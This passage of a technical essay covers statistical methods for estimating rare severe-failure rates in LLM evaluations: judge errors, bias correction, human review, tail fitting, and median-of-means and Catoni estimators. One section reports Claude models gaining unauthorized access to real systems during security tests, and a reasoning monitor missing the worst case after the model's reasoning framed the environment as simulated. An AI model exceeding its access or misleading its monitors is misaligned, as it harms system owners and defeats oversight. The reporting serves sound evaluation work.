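*ERRORQUAKE*, which scores the severity of factual errors from 0 to 4, reports a similar problem at the top of its scale. In a pilot with 100 responses, an expert confirmed only 33% of the judges' scores at or above 2, 18% at or above 2.5, and 22% at or above 3. The judges caught every response that the expert rated as severe, but the reported percentages imply that there were only two such responses at each of the two higher thresholds, too few to establish a sensitivity of 100%.

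### Judges also miss failures

Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, three of the four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged compliant responses. For one of them, Fanar, misses outnumbered false flags by about 14 to 1 with one prompt and 20 to 1 with another. Fanar's safety filter often blocked it from judging the responses that contained violations.

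A low flag rate from such a judge is weak evidence about the model under test. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitors customer transactions handled by AI agents and recognizes only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. According to the paper, if such a judge reports a rate of 0%, nobody can put an upper limit on the true failure rate without independent human data.

Monitors may be most likely to miss the worst failures. In 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Its new monitors, which read the model's written reasoning, would have caught three of these incidents but missed the one the company considered most concerning, because Claude's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A sensitivity of 90% measured on typical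 severe failures may therefore be too optimistic for the worst ones.

A judge also can't catch failures in transcripts it isn't given. Anthropic's initial search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of such access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

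### Correcting the rate for known judge error

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, they can correct the rate of severe flags. Let p be the true rate of severe failures, r the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate. The judge then flags a share q of all outputs:

q = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

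For A, this is (0.005895 − 0.005) / (0.9 − 0.005) = 0.001, the true rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply this formula to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show that the uncorrected rate is too high whenever the true rate is below f / (f + 1 − r). This threshold is 4.8% for the judge in the example, so its uncorrected rate is too high when severe failures are rare, even though it misses one in ten of them. They also provide a confidence interval that reflects both the size of the test and the number of human labels used to measure r and f.

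The formula becomes unstable when the true rate is lower than the false-alarm rate, because it then takes the difference between two nearly equal numbers. A test of 2,000 outputs from A produces 11.8 flags on average, and the correction subtracts 10 of them as expected false alarms. The number of flags has a standard deviation of 3.4 across tests, and about 37% of tests produce 10 or fewer, which makes the corrected rate zero or negative. The corrected rate has a standard error of 0.19%, almost twice the rate being estimated.

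Small mistakes in f have a similar effect. If the evaluator believes the false-alarm rate is 0.4% instead of 0.5%, the corrected rate averages 0.21%, twice the true value. If they believe it is 0.6%, the average is negative. People would have to label about 19,000 harmless outputs to estimate f to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence, which is nearly ten times the work of reviewing the entire test.

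*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a language model to find police crash reports that mention a pregnancy, reaches the same conclusion. When the true rate is near one in 1,000, the paper says, any specificity short of near perfection makes the corrected count "meaningless". (Specificity is 1 − f.)

A weak judge causes a different kind of instability. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) focuses on the denominator, r − f, also known as Youden's J. When J is small, the formula magnifies every error in the numerator. The judge in the example has a J of 0.895, so a high J does not guarantee a stable correction for rare failures.

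Fiedler also warns against using one set of error rates to correct the scores of several models. In one comparison on biology questions, a judge had a J of 0.09 on the answers of Gemma 3 and 0.38 on those of Qwen 2.5. In this case study, Fiedler found that sharing error rates between models can reverse the apparent direction of a difference. The same could happen with models A and B if the judge's false-alarm rate is 0.5% on A but 0.6% on B. If the evaluator uses 0.5% for both, the corrected rate averages 0.10% for A and 0.12% for B, although B's true rate is a tenth of A's.

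Another approach, prediction-powered inference, takes the average human score on a set of reviewed outputs and adjusts it according to the difference between the judge's average on all outputs and its average on the reviewed ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that in large samples this estimator has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues object that it can be biased if the reviewed outputs come from a different distribution than the test, a problem the evaluator can avoid by choosing them at random from the test itself. But a random set of 200 outputs from A contains no severe failure 82% of the time, so the human scores usually provide no direct information about severe failures.

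Some evaluators only need to know whether a failure rate is below a fixed limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this purpose that accounts for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. The test limits the chance of wrongly certifying a model, even in finite samples, but its chance of certifying a safe model depends on the quality of the judge.

### Having people review the flags

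When severe failures are rare, it is simpler to have people review every severe flag. For A, that means reviewing about 12 of its 2,000 outputs. The reviewers would confirm about two flags and give the other ten outputs new scores. They should not automatically set those scores to zero, since Dobi and colleagues report that their labeler's false alarms are usually borderline rather than harmless.

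Reviewing only the flags creates a bias of its own. Every correction lowers the average, while the severe failures that the judge missed keep their low scores. People therefore need to review a random sample of the unflagged outputs as well. The estimated rate of severe failures is then

p = (C + M × U / m) / n

where C is the number of confirmed flags, U the number of unflagged outputs, m the number of unflagged outputs reviewed, M the number of severe failures found among those, and n the total number of outputs. The factor U / m scales up the misses found in the sample to all unflagged outputs. *Counting the Uncounted* similarly estimates the missed cases separately and adds them. It applies the error correction only to reports that a first screen had selected, about 78% of which were real, so the subtraction is stable there.

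The estimate of the misses is unbiased but varies widely between tests. The unflagged outputs from A contain only 0.2 severe failures on average, so a random sample of 200 includes one in about 2% of tests. When it does, the formula counts it as about ten severe failures, which adds about 5 to the estimated expected harm. A sample this small is more useful for detecting a judge that misses many severe failures. If 2% of the unflagged outputs were severe failures, for example because the judge missed an entire category of harm, a sample of 200 would have a 98% chance of containing at least one.

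The evaluator can get a steadier estimate of sensitivity by giving the judge outputs that people have already identified as severe. If the judge flags 180 out of 200, its estimated sensitivity is 0.9, and dividing the confirmed rate by 0.9 corrects for the misses. This only works if severe failures in the test are as easy for the judge to recognize as the known ones.

Human reviewers make mistakes too, or apply a different standard from the rubric. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) checked three judges that look for unauthorized actions by coding agents. For each judge, a person reviewed ten cases without seeing the verdict: four the judge had flagged, three it had not, and three borderline ones. The reviewer agreed with two judges on every case they could decide, but disagreed with the third on three cases in which an agent had edited only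 comments or documentation while answering a question. The reviewer thought these edits didn't matter, but any edit counted under the rubric, so the researchers sided with the judge. They also note that ten cases per judge can reveal serious miscalibration but are too few to establish precise error rates.

Pinterest combines both kinds of review. People check a random subsample of the daily labels, and when the estimated rate jumps, experts examine the positives that most influence the estimate before anyone accepts the change as real. An evaluator with limited resources for review could likewise start with the outputs that would change the average most.

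### How heavy is the tail?

Once the evaluator trusts the extreme scores, they may want to know how quickly scores become rarer as they rise. If the decline is slow, outputs much worse than any in the sample could be common enough to matter. The standard method for studying this is called peaks over threshold. The analyst picks a high threshold u, such as the 95% quantile, and keeps only the amounts by which scores exceed it. For a wide range of distributions, these exceedances approach a generalized Pareto distribution as u rises:

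P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy / β)^(−1/ξ)

Here X is the harm score, β sets the scale of the exceedances, and the shape parameter ξ determines how heavy the tail is. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y / β), the exponential distribution.

| Shape ξ | Behavior of the tail | Chance that an exceedance is larger than 10β |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | ends at 2β above the threshold | 0 |
| 0 | falls exponentially | 1 in 22,000 |
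| 0.5 | falls as a power of y; infinite variance | 1 in 36 |
| 1 | falls as a power of y; infinite mean | 1 in 11 |

Estimating ξ requires many exceedances. With k exceedances, the standard error of the estimate is approximately (1 + ξ) / √k. A test of 2,000 outputs from model A has about two scores above 1, each exactly 1,000, so they provide no information about the shape of the tail.

### Zhou's test of tail shape

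In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) asked whether ξ distinguishes language models that have the same average score and the same CVaR. Four open models each completed 30,000 prompts, and a classifier called Detoxify gave every completion a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Before the full run, Zhou fixed five checks that any pair of models had to pass:

1. The difference in average score is negligible.
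2. The difference in CVaR for the worst 10% is negligible.
3. Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
4. The generalized Pareto distribution fits each model's exceedances.
5. The estimate of ξ moves by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points.

The two estimates then had to differ by more than 0.10, with confidence intervals that did not overlap.

A pilot with 2,000 prompts showed why the third check is needed. It compared Qwen2.5-3B with the same model given inputs containing random noise. The estimates of ξ were 0.69 and 0.97, a difference of 0.28, and the distribution appeared to fit well. But a 95% threshold left only 100 exceedances, so the difference had a standard error of about 0.26. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

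Zhou calculates that detecting a true difference of 0.10 with 80% power takes about 1,570 exceedances per model, or 31,400 prompts at a 95% threshold. Both figures assume ξ is near 0. At the values of about 0.9 found in the larger run, the same formula gives 3.6 times as many.

Values that high should have raised suspicion anyway. A ξ of 1 or more implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for a score that cannot exceed 1. Zhou attributes the high estimates to this upper limit and replaced each score s with its logit, ln(s / (1 − s)), which has no upper limit. After this change the distribution fit all four models at a 99% threshold, and the estimates fell to around zero:

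| Model | ξ from original scores, 95% threshold | ξ from logits, 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | −0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | −0.10 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | −0.18 |

Zhou concludes that the true tails are light, but this holds only on the logit scale. Like SHARP's log-risk, the logit stretches the top of the scale, so using it means choosing severity weights. It also can't recover differences that are missing from the classifier's scores. For example, Detoxify gave almost the same score, between 0.995 and 0.998, to a fictional murder threat, a football fan's rant and an argument between bus passengers.

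No pair of models both passed all of the checks and differed in ξ. At a 97% threshold, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B appeared to differ by 0.14, but the estimate changed too much at neighboring thresholds. An analyst who tried only the 97% threshold would have reported this difference as real.

The negative result is weak too. Only this one pair had similar enough averages and CVaRs to compare, and its difference at the final 99% threshold was 0.095, just under the minimum of 0.10. That threshold leaves about 300 exceedances from 30,000 prompts, fewer than the 500 that Zhou's own third check requires. Even with at least 1,500 exceedances, the paper's simulations show that the procedure would detect a true difference of exactly 0.10 only about 46% of the time. The study therefore gives good reasons to distrust estimates of ξ from small tests, but it can't rule out that models differ in tail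 shape.

Zhou also rescored the completions by how low a probability another language model assigned to their text. The generalized Pareto distribution didn't fit these scores for any model. The most extreme completions included website code and a stray end-of-text marker, neither of which is a severe failure.

### ERRORQUAKE's evidence that models differ

*ERRORQUAKE* reaches the opposite conclusion about tails. It tested 21 open models on factual questions and scored their errors on a scale with nine levels, from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. To describe the tail, it borrows a formula from the study of earthquakes:

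log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, a reflects the overall number of errors, and b is the slope. With each additional point of severity, errors become ten times rarer if b is 1 but only about three times rarer if b is 0.5, so a lower b means a heavier tail.

The main result is that, according to human scores, 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had error rates less than five percentage points apart but non-overlapping 95% intervals for b. Judge scores gave only 31 such pairs. The paper attributes the gap to judges compressing the upper end of the scale. An expert audited 340 answers that judges had scored 2 and found that 33.5% deserved a 0 or a 0.5. The corresponding rate for human raters was 13.7%.

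The human data described in the paper can't support the figure of 85. Three experts scored 519 responses from 15 models, which is about 35 per model, and 15 models form only 105 pairs. With 35 responses per model, the paper's formula for the standard error of b would give overlapping intervals even for the models with the lowest and highest human-based slopes, 0.72 and 1.27. The paper also mentions human scores for 186,521 responses, but the appendix it cites for them compares two versions of the benchmark instead. The benchmark's size is also unclear. The paper gives it as 10,000 questions, but eight subjects with five difficulty levels of 100 questions each make 4,000.

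The paper's leading example also compares slopes fitted to different parts of the scale. According to the full results, DeepSeek-V3.2's slope of 0.655 is fitted to all its errors, while Ministral-14B's slope of 1.122 is fitted only to errors scoring 2.5 or more. The two models have the same error rate, so if the slopes were comparable, DeepSeek's lower slope would mean that its errors are more often catastrophic. But the models' rates of errors scoring 3 or more are practically identical, at 4,261 and 4,260 per million questions.

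The paper's finding about model size also depends on the cutoff. When the cutoff was selected separately for each model, larger models had heavier tails (a correlation of −0.56 between size and b), but with a fixed cutoff of 1.5 they had lighter tails (a correlation of +0.84). The paper attributes the reversal to a real difference between moderate and severe errors, but it could also come from fitting different models over different ranges.

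A prediction test the researchers had specified in advance also failed. They fitted b to errors on easy questions and used it to predict the number of errors scoring 3 or more on hard ones. Only 4 of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual count, and 17 were too low.

The rate of severe errors works better here than the slope. When the researchers compared how often models with similar error rates made errors of 3 or more, 58 pairs differed significantly after correction for multiple testing. This comparison doesn't require fitting a curve, but it relies on judge scores and so includes many false flags. It still supports the claim that models with similar error rates can differ in how often they fail severely.

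### "Heavy-tailed" on a bounded scale

Bounded scores can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, so *ERRORQUAKE* uses the term when higher scores become rarer more slowly than they would under an exponential distribution, within the range of the scale. 17 of its 21 models meet that definition. This result depends on how the designers spaced the levels, since weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 could give the same outputs a much heavier tail. Harm may be heavy-tailed even if the scores are not, because outputs with the same maximum score can differ in how harmful they are.

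For averaging, it matters more whether a few outputs dominate the total, as they do for model A. The evaluator can check this by calculating the share of total harm that comes from the highest few scores, but a sample that contains no severe failures won't reveal the problem. The maximum score guarantees a finite variance, but on a scale from 0 to 1,000 the variance could still be as high as 250,000, about 250 times A's actual variance.

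## The median-of-means estimator

The median-of-means estimator still uses averages, but only of small parts of the sample. An evaluator

1. splits the n harm scores at random into k blocks of equal size,
2. averages the scores in each block, and
3. takes the median of the k averages, which is the middle one, or the midpoint of the middle two if k is even.

Suppose twelve scores are split into three blocks: (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1000, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). The block averages are 0.25, 250 and 0.5, so the estimate is their median, 0.5, while the sample mean is 83.6. The estimate would still be 0.5 if the highest score were a million.

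Nemirovsky and Yudin used the median-of-means idea in 1983 for optimization with noisy data, and Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani used it in 1986 for sampling from large discrete structures. Alon, Matias and Szegedy (1996), in *The space complexity of approximating the frequency moments*, used it to estimate statistics of a data stream too long to store. They could design the random quantities they averaged, and in their algorithm for the sum of squared counts, each quantity has a standard deviation of at most 1.4 times the number they wanted to estimate. An evaluator can't redesign Model A's harm scores, which have a standard deviation 30 times the expected harm.

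### Why the error is bounded

The proof in Lugosi and Mendelson takes two steps. Each block contains m = n / k outputs, so its average has variance σ² / m. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average misses the expected harm by more than 2σ / √m with probability at most 1/4. We call a block bad when this happens. The median of the averages can miss by more than 2σ / √m only if at least half of the blocks are bad, because otherwise more than half of the averages lie within that distance of the expected harm, and so does their median.

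The second step bounds the chance of so many bad blocks. The blocks share no outputs, so they are independent, and the number of bad ones is at worst a binomial count with k trials and probability 1/4. Its average is k / 4, so half of the blocks being bad means an excess of k / 4. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities strays from its average, gives this a probability of at most

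exp(−2k × (1/4)²) = exp(−k / 8)

With k = 8 log(1/δ), rounded up, this is at most δ (the logarithm is natural). Replacing m by n / k in 2σ / √m then gives the guarantee: apart from rounding, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate misses the expected harm by no more than

σ × √(32 log(1/δ) / n)

This is a sub-Gaussian guarantee, meaning that the bound grows with the required confidence only as fast as it would for normally distributed data. If the evaluator wants to be wrong once in 1,000 tests instead of once in 20, the bound grows by a factor of 1.5, whereas Chebyshev's bound for the sample mean grows by a factor of 7. But the constant 32 is large, so for model A with 2,000 outputs and a δ of 0.05, the median-of-means bound is 6.9 and Chebyshev's is 3.16. Median-of-means has the smaller bound only when δ is below about 0.006. At a δ of 0.001, its bound is 10.5 and Chebyshev's is 22.3.

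### Scores with infinite variance

The proof needs the variance only to show that a single block is unlikely to be bad, so a weaker condition can take its place. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, studied repeated choices between options with random payoffs. They assume only that v, the average of |X − μ|^(1+ε), is finite for some ε between 0 and 1, where μ is the true mean. With about 8 log(1/δ) blocks, the estimate exceeds μ with probability at least 1 − δ by no more than

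(12v)^(1/(1+ε)) × (16 log(e^(1/8)/δ) / n)^(ε/(1+ε))

The same bound holds for estimates that are too low. When ε is 1, the variance is finite and the error shrinks with the square root of n, as before. When ε is 1/2, the error shrinks only with the cube root, so halving it takes eight times as many outputs instead of four. According to *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues, 2015), no estimator can improve on this rate. Scores on a scale with a maximum always have finite variance, so this version of the bound matters for open-ended measures such as financial losses.

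### The result on model A

For a δ of 0.05, 8 log(1/δ) is 23.97, so the evaluator needs 24 blocks. The 2,000 outputs fill 24 blocks of 83, with eight left over.

A block of 83 outputs from A has a 92% chance (0.999 to the power 83) of containing no severe failure. Its average is then the number of minor harms, typically about four, divided by 83, or roughly 0.05. In the other 8% of blocks, a severe failure raises the average by about 12. On average, two of the 24 blocks contain one. Severe failures affect the median only if they occur in at least 12 blocks, which happens in about one test in 14 million. The estimate is therefore nearly always between 0.036 and 0.060, while A's expected harm is 1.049.

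The sample mean underestimates the true mean by this much only in the 13.5% of tests whose samples contain no severe failure, while median-of-means does so even when the sample contains some. Eleven severe failures in 2,000 outputs would give a sample mean of about 5.5, but they can affect at most 11 of the 24 blocks, so the median block mean would still be roughly 0.1. The estimate for model B is near 0.2, so median-of-means ranks the two models in the wrong order.

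This is consistent with the guarantee, since the actual error is about 1 and the guarantee allows 6.9. Estimating A's expected harm as 0 without testing it would also be within the bound. With 24 blocks, the guaranteed error falls below A's expected harm only at about 87,000 outputs.

The median-of-means estimator underestimates A's expected harm because the block averages are skewed. Each block average is an unbiased estimate, so their mean over many blocks is 1.049, but the estimator takes their median, which is about 0.05. The mean and median are equal for symmetric distributions and differ by at most one standard deviation for any distribution. For averages of 83 outputs from A, the standard deviation is 3.5, so the proof does not rule out a bias as large as A's entire expected harm.

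### How many severe failures the median needs

The point at which severe failures begin to count follows from their rate. If each output is a severe failure with probability p, a block of m outputs contains none with probability (1 − p)^m, which is close to e^(−mp). This falls to one half when

m × p = log 2 ≈ 0.69

The whole sample has k × m outputs, so at that point it contains 0.69k severe failures on average. With 24 blocks, that is about 17 severe failures, which requires about 16,600 outputs from A or 166,000 from B. The rule doesn't depend on the score of a severe failure. If A's severe failures scored a million instead of 1,000, the estimate from 2,000 outputs would still be about 0.05.

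The estimate is still inaccurate at the threshold. With 16,600 outputs, each block has about 693, and one severe failure adds 1.44 to a block's average. The estimate is about 0.05 in 42% of tests, about 1.49 in another 42%, and halfway between those values in the rest. It is almost never close to 1.049, whereas the sample mean of the same outputs has a standard error of 0.25.

### A bound that includes the skew

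Minsker and Strawn (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation*, derived a bound with a separate term for this bias. They were interested in data spread over many computers, where each computer averages its own share and k may be large. Let ρ be the average of |X − μ|³ divided by σ³, a measure similar to skewness. With probability at least 1 − 4e^(−2s), the error is at most

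σ × (1.43 × ρ / m + 3 × √(s / n))

The second term is sub-Gaussian and doesn't depend on the number of blocks. The first term, which the paper calls a "bias" caused by asymmetry, grows as the blocks get smaller. It comes from the Berry-Esseen theorem, which limits how far the distribution of an average can be from a normal one, and therefore from a symmetric one.

If ρ is moderate, the bias term does not exceed the random error in order of magnitude when k is at most about √n. Minsker and Strawn illustrated this with simulated data from a skewed distribution with a mean of 0.333 and a median of 0.189. The typical error was mostly flat up to k = √n, and the bias became visible beyond that.

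The √n rule leaves out a factor that depends on the skew. Lugosi and Mendelson give the sufficient condition as k ≤ (2 / ρ) × √n. For 2,000 outputs, √n is about 45, and A's ρ is 31.6, so k can be at most 2.8 under this condition. Using 24 blocks exceeds that limit, even though 24 is below √n. Two blocks would meet the condition, but the median of two block averages is their midpoint, which is the sample mean.

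The bound also has a precondition, which A fails by a wide margin:

0.4748 × ρ / √m + √(s / k) ≤ 0.33

With 24 blocks of 83 outputs and a δ of 0.05, the left side is about 1.9. Even with the best k, about 80, A would need around 660,000 outputs to meet the condition.

### Choosing the number of blocks

The 24 blocks come from Hoeffding's inequality, which is cautious. Calculating the binomial probability exactly shows that nine blocks are enough for a δ of 0.05, and the guaranteed error for A falls from 6.9 to 4.2. Devroye and colleagues use a different proof with only log(1/δ) blocks, rounded up. That makes three blocks, with a guaranteed error of about 6.7. The choice has a large effect on what the estimate includes:

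| Blocks | Outputs per block | Tests of A in which the estimate includes no severe failure | Outputs from A needed for half the blocks to contain one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the sample mean) | 2,000 | 13.5% | 700 |
| 3 | 667 | 52% | 2,100 |
| 9 | 222 | 98% | 6,200 |
| 24 | 83 | over 99.99% | 16,600 |
| 45 | 44 | over 99.99% | 31,200 |

An evaluator who uses median-of-means should therefore choose, before seeing the scores, the smallest k that gives the required δ. They should also count the severe failures in the sample. If there are fewer than about 0.69k, the estimate probably describes only the minor harms.

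Because k depends on δ, two evaluators who want different levels of confidence get different estimates from the same scores, which Lugosi and Mendelson consider undesirable. For data that meet the precondition of the Minsker-Strawn bound, a single k works for a range of confidence levels, which avoids this problem. For such data, the estimator's variance in large samples is π/2 times that of the sample mean, so its standard error is only about 25% higher.

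### Repeating the random split

The estimate also depends on which outputs land in which block. For A with 2,000 outputs, nearly every split gives about 0.05, but near the threshold, two splits of the same scores can give 0.05 and 1.49. The guarantee holds only if the split doesn't depend on the scores, so it no longer applies if an evaluator tries several splits and keeps the most convenient result. Fixing the random seed in advance prevents this.

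A more thorough remedy is to take the median of the means of all possible blocks of m outputs, including overlapping ones. Minsker and Strawn prove that the resulting guarantee is at least as good. There are usually far too many blocks to compute them all, but an evaluator can draw a few thousand at random, and the difference from the full calculation typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number drawn.

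Overlapping blocks can also reduce the random error. In large samples, the ordinary estimator's error bound has a leading constant of √π, or 1.77. *Efficient median of means estimator* (Minsker, 2023) lowers this to √2, or 1.41, the smallest value any estimator can achieve. The method cuts the data into pieces smaller than a block, averages every combination of pieces that adds up to a full block, and takes the median of those averages. It requires slightly more than a finite variance. Minsker notes that using a random selection of combinations gives the same limiting distribution, but leaves open whether the sharp finite-sample bound still holds.

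Neither method removes the skew bias. If every possible block of 83 is used, more than half of the blocks contain a severe failure only when the sample of 2,000 has at least 17 severe failures. A's samples have two on average.

### Keeping related prompts together

Evaluators often test several paraphrases of one prompt, or draw several outputs from the same prompt. If one of these outputs is a severe failure, the others are more likely to be severe failures too. The evaluator should therefore randomly assign whole groups of related outputs to blocks. The proof by Devroye and colleagues requires the block averages to be independent, with the same mean and a bounded variance, but outputs within a block may depend on one another.

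Splitting a prompt's outputs across blocks can let a few prompts determine the estimate. Suppose an evaluator draws ten outputs from each of 200 prompts, and two of the prompts produce a severe failure every time. If the 20 failures are scattered at random over 24 blocks, they reach about 14 blocks on average, enough to raise the estimate from about 0.05 to about 12. If each prompt's outputs stay together, the failures affect at most two blocks and the estimate stays low. The estimate from scattered outputs happens to be closer to the sample mean of about 10, but it has no guarantee because the blocks are not independent.

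Grouping makes the guaranteed error larger, since related outputs provide less information than independent ones. If each group has g outputs and the scores within a group have correlation r, the variance of a block average grows by a factor of 1 + (g − 1) × r. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 5.5, so the bound is 2.3 times as wide.

A block should not consist of a single harm category. If one block contained all the cybersecurity prompts and another all the medical ones, the blocks would have different means, and the median of those means would describe the middle category instead of the expected harm across all uses.

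## Catoni's estimator

Median-of-means estimates A's expected harm at about 0.05 because most of the blocks contain no severe failure. Catoni's estimator uses all 2,000 scores in one equation instead of dividing them into blocks. Every severe failure raises the estimate, though by less than it raises the sample mean.

Lugosi and Mendelson introduce the method through a property of the sample mean, which is the value y at which the deviations X − y of all the scores add up to zero. In a sample of 2,000, a score of 1,000 has a deviation of about 1,000, and y must rise by 0.5 to balance it. Catoni's method compresses the deviations before adding them. An evaluator

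1. multiplies each deviation by a small positive number α (alpha), which gives x = α(X − y),
2. replaces x by ψ(x), which is log(1 + x + x²/2) if x is positive and −log(1 − x + x²/2) if it is negative, and
3. finds the y at which the n values of ψ(x) add up to zero.

The sum falls as y rises, so the evaluator can find y by bisection. They start with the range from the lowest to the highest score, compute the sum at the midpoint, and keep the upper half if the sum is positive and the lower half if it is negative. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, twenty steps locate y to within 0.001.

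The function hardly changes small values of x but compresses large ones. It turns 0.1 into 0.0998, 1 into 0.92, 10 into 4.1 and 1,000 into 13.1. Minor harms therefore count almost in full, while a severe failure counts for less than its score. Because the function never levels off, the estimator discards no scores, and raising any score raises the estimate for a given α.

The amount of compression depends on α. Catoni recommends

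α = √(2 log(1/δ) / (n × (σ² + η²)))

where η is the guaranteed error, given below. Since α falls as n grows, larger tests compress severe failures less. On model A, a score of 1,000 counts as about 813 in a test of 2,000 outputs and about 994 in a test of 200,000. Catoni contrasts this with classical robust statistics, in which the cutoff depends on how contaminated the data are and the target may be some other center of the distribution than its mean.

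### The exponential-moment proof

Let R(y) be the sum of the n values of ψ. Since ψ(x) is never more than log(1 + x + x²/2), e^ψ(x) is at most 1 + x + x²/2. The average of this expression depends only on the expected harm μ and the variance:

1 + α(μ − y) + α²(σ² + (μ − y)²) / 2

The outputs are independent, so the average of e^(R(y)) is at most this expression raised to the power n. Without the logarithm in ψ, the proof would require the average of e^(αX), which is infinite for heavy-tailed scores.

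Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. Applying it to e^R(y) and taking logarithms shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(y) < nα(μ − y) + nα²(σ² + (μ − y)²) / 2 + log(1/δ)

At some y above μ, the right side equals zero. R is negative there, so the estimate, where R is zero, must lie below that y. A mirror-image argument gives a limit below μ, which also fails with probability at most δ. Both limits lie at a distance from μ of roughly

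ασ² / 2 + log(1/δ) / (nα)

Raising α increases the first term and lowering it increases the second. The recommended α balances them and gives the guarantee: if n is greater than 2 log(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate misses the expected harm by no more than

η = √(2σ² log(1/δ) / (n − 2 log(1/δ)))

Here δ applies to each side separately, so 95% confidence requires a δ of 0.025. For A with 2,000 outputs, the bound is 1.92, compared with 3.16 from Chebyshev's bound for the sample mean. At 99.9% confidence, the bounds are 2.77 and 22.3. Devroye and colleagues explain that no method can do much better when δ is small, because the guarantee must also cover normal distributions, for which the sample mean is optimal and has the same leading constant, √2.

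### A sample with two severe failures

Suppose a sample from A contains two severe failures, 98 outputs scoring 1 and 1,900 scoring 0. Its sample mean happens to equal the expected harm, 1.049. With the true σ of 31.6, α is about 0.0019, so a severe failure has an x of about 1.92. The function turns this into 1.56, and dividing by α gives 813. Balancing two deviations of 813 and the 98 minor harms against the other outputs gives

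(2 × 813 + 98) / 1,998 ≈ 0.86

with a margin of 1.92.

Each severe failure adds about 0.41 to the estimate, instead of the 0.5 it adds to the sample mean. Over many tests, the estimates for A average about 0.86, which is 18% too low, but their standard deviation is 0.57, compared with 0.71 for the sample mean. A sample without severe failures gives an estimate of 0.05, which is within 1.92 of the true mean. The error exceeds 1.92 only when the sample contains eight or more severe failures, which happens in about one in 1,000 tests. If the evaluator also knows B's σ, the estimator ranks the two models correctly in about 82% of tests, compared with 81% for the sample mean.

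Different estimates can have the same guarantee, however, because Catoni's proof works for any non-decreasing function between −log(1 − x + x²/2) and log(1 + x + x²/2). The flattest function he describes stops growing at log 2, so no score can count for more than about 361. Using it lowers the estimate for the same sample from 0.86 to 0.41 but leaves the margin at 1.92. An evaluator who wants the estimate to reflect the severe failures as much as possible should use the steepest function, the one described above, which Catoni notes gives the estimate closest to the sample mean.

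### The variance depends on the rare failures

The calculation used the true σ, which a real evaluator doesn't know. Suppose they take σ from an earlier run of 2,000 outputs that contained no severe failure. That run's standard deviation is 0.216, which makes α about 150 times too large. The table shows the results for the same sample with this value of σ and three others.

| σ supplied | Where it comes from | A score of 1,000 counts as | Estimate | Margin |
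|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.216 | Earlier run without severe failures | 38 | 0.09 | 0.013 |
| 31.6 | True value | 813 | 0.86 | 1.92 |
| 70.7 | Severe-failure rate of at most 0.5% | 932 | 0.98 | 4.30 |
| 500 | Maximum score of 1,000 | 997 | 1.05 | 30.4 |

With a σ of 0.216, the estimator nearly removes the effect of the two severe failures and gives a margin of 0.013, so the evaluator would be confident in an estimate less than a tenth of the true value. To tune the estimator, the evaluator must already know roughly how common and how bad severe failures are, because they account for nearly all of A's variance.

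Computing σ from the current sample doesn't solve this, since that sample may contain no severe failures either. Catoni points out that estimating the variance with predictable accuracy requires further prior information about the distribution, for example about its higher moments.

A safe alternative is to supply an upper limit on the variance. Lugosi and Mendelson note that the guarantee still holds with the limit in place of σ². On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the variance can't exceed 250,000, and the last row of the table uses this limit. The estimate is then practically the sample mean, and the margin is 29 times A's expected harm. Getting the margin below 1 would take about 1.8 million outputs.

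Outside evidence about the rate of severe failures gives a tighter limit on the variance. If at most 0.5% of outputs score up to 1,000 and the rest score at most 1, the variance is at most about 0.005 × 1,000² = 5,000, and the margin falls to 4.30. A small test that happened to produce no severe failures is not sufficient evidence for such a rate.

Another option is to use a known limit on the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by σ⁴. With such a limit, Catoni's method can estimate the variance reliably and compute a valid interval from the data. The kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and about 998 for A. Catoni's rule of thumb, designed for very high confidence, requires about 167 outputs per unit of kurtosis, or about 166,000 outputs for A.

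### Lepski's method

Catoni also adapts Lepski's method, which needs no upper bound on the variance. The evaluator lists possible values of σ, computes an interval for each, and splits δ among them so that all the intervals with a large enough σ are likely to contain the true mean at once. Starting with the largest σ, they intersect the intervals one at a time, stop before the intersection becomes empty, and use its midpoint as the estimate.

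The guaranteed error is about twice as large as with a known σ, plus an increase from splitting δ. Catoni adds that this bound is "no longer observable", meaning the evaluator can't compute it because it depends on the true variance.

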